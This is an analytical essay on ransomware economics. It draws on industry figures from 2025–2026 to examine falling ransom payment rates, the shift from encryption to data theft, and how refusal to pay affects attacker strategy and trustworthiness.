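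The flaw used in the Accellion campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. The median ransom among Coveware's clients at the end of 2025 was $325,000, so one or two payments of that size could pay for such a flaw. Coveware knows only about its own cases, and other victims of the Cleo attack may have paid.

### Stealing instead of locking

Many gangs now steal data without locking any files. Better backups may be part of the reason, since a victim who can restore his files doesn't need to buy a key. But theft is also faster and simpler than locking a network, so one gang can attack many more victims, and it would have this advantage even if no victim refused to pay. Mantas Sabeckis of Nord Security thinks this is probably a big part of why attacks keep increasing.

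The shift to theft may explain some of the refusals. Among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of those whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with locked files paid, close to the average of about 50% over four years. Suppose half of the victims with locked files pay, and 15% of the others. If attackers cut the share of attacks that lock files from 80% to 40%, the overall payment rate falls from 43% to 29%, even though no victim has become less willing to pay.

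Gangs may return to locking files because stealing data brings in so few payments. Coveware expects some to do so, and its *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) found payments concentrated among groups that still encrypt files. In the Sophos survey, the share of attacks that locked data rose from 50% to 56% in a year. Gangs could be responding to refusal, but they may simply have got past more defences.

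### Larger demands

Among large companies, the median ransom demand also nearly doubled to $2 million, and the median payment reached $1.54 million, according to Sophos figures in Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). But both medians fell for mid-sized organisations, so attackers can't simply be charging everyone more to make up for refusals.

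Refusal alone doesn't give a gang a reason to raise its price. If half of its victims refuse to pay any price, its income halves, but the most profitable price to charge the rest stays the same. That price changes only if the people who refuse are those who would have paid least.

That would also raise the median payment without any change in demands. If five victims pay 10, 20, 50, 100 and 400, the median is 50. If the first three refuse, the median rises to 250, although nobody is paying more. A few large payments can similarly raise the average. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's average payment rose by 176% while its median halved. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a handful of large payments over stolen data, many of them in a campaign against law firms.

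### Learning to choose

When most people pay, Mallory has little reason to find out who will, but once many refuse, it may be worth checking. Suppose he could spend 1 per person to learn exactly who would pay, and that each letter costs him 2 and each exposure 1. He does better to write to everyone while more than two thirds of people would pay. Below that, he does better to check first and write only to those who will pay. Writing to everyone stops being profitable when fewer than 27% would pay, but checking first stays profitable until fewer than one person in eight would.

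Refusal can therefore make some blind threateners responsive instead of driving them out. This helps Bob if people know that he refuses, but those who give in then receive more of the threats.

Some ransomware gangs have become more selective. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on larger ones. The Silent Ransom Group, which ran the campaign against law firms, studies partners' profiles on their firms' websites and calls them, posing as technical support. In some cases, its members have walked into an office and copied files.

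But these attackers seem to choose victims for their sensitive data, not for a record of paying. Check Point still says that attackers choose most victims opportunistically. A victim's record of paying may become easier to find, though. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that leaked chat logs named several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

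### When attackers stop keeping their word

Many victims refuse because they doubt that payment will achieve anything, not because they want to deter the next attacker. When police broke into the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. Many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because they thought it had a strong financial reason to keep its promises. In 2026 a South African technology company, MIP Holdings, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data. The gang later listed MIP's clients as victims to extort money from them too.

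A victim who expects this should also refuse under causal decision theory, even if no future attacker will hear about the refusal. The fall in payment rates therefore doesn't show that organisations have adopted a policy of refusing threats.

Refusal may also make attackers less trustworthy. Suppose Mallory could sell Bob's secret for 3 after Bob pays him. He keeps his promise not to sell if breaking it would cost him more than 3 in later payments. If most of his future targets will refuse, he has less to lose, so he sells the secret. Gangs that don't expect to last are similarly tempted to break their promises. One called Orova appeared in July 2026, listed 35 victims in August and only two in September. As more gangs break their promises, more victims have a reason to refuse, which further weakens the gangs' incentive to keep them.

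### Other causes

Several causes of the rise in attacks are unrelated to refusal. One possible cause, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is artificial intelligence, which helps attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Nord Security thinks police action against several big gangs held attacks down in 2025 and the market has since recovered. It also sees a rivalry between The Gentlemen and another gang, Qilin, whose leaders fell out over money. Police action may also have increased the number of groups by scattering members of large gangs into small ones. According to Chainalysis, many of these small groups use badly written ransomware that victims can undo without paying, which would also lower the payment rate.

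The figures also give little evidence that attackers who don't need money are taking over. The most likely examples are the individuals and very small groups that Veeam calls lone wolves, some of whom want attention or have political aims. They accounted for 13% of Coveware's cases in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 6% in the third, and most of them may want money anyway. Attackers who do want money have had little reason to leave if at least a fifth of victims still pay and an attack costs a tiny fraction of the ransom.
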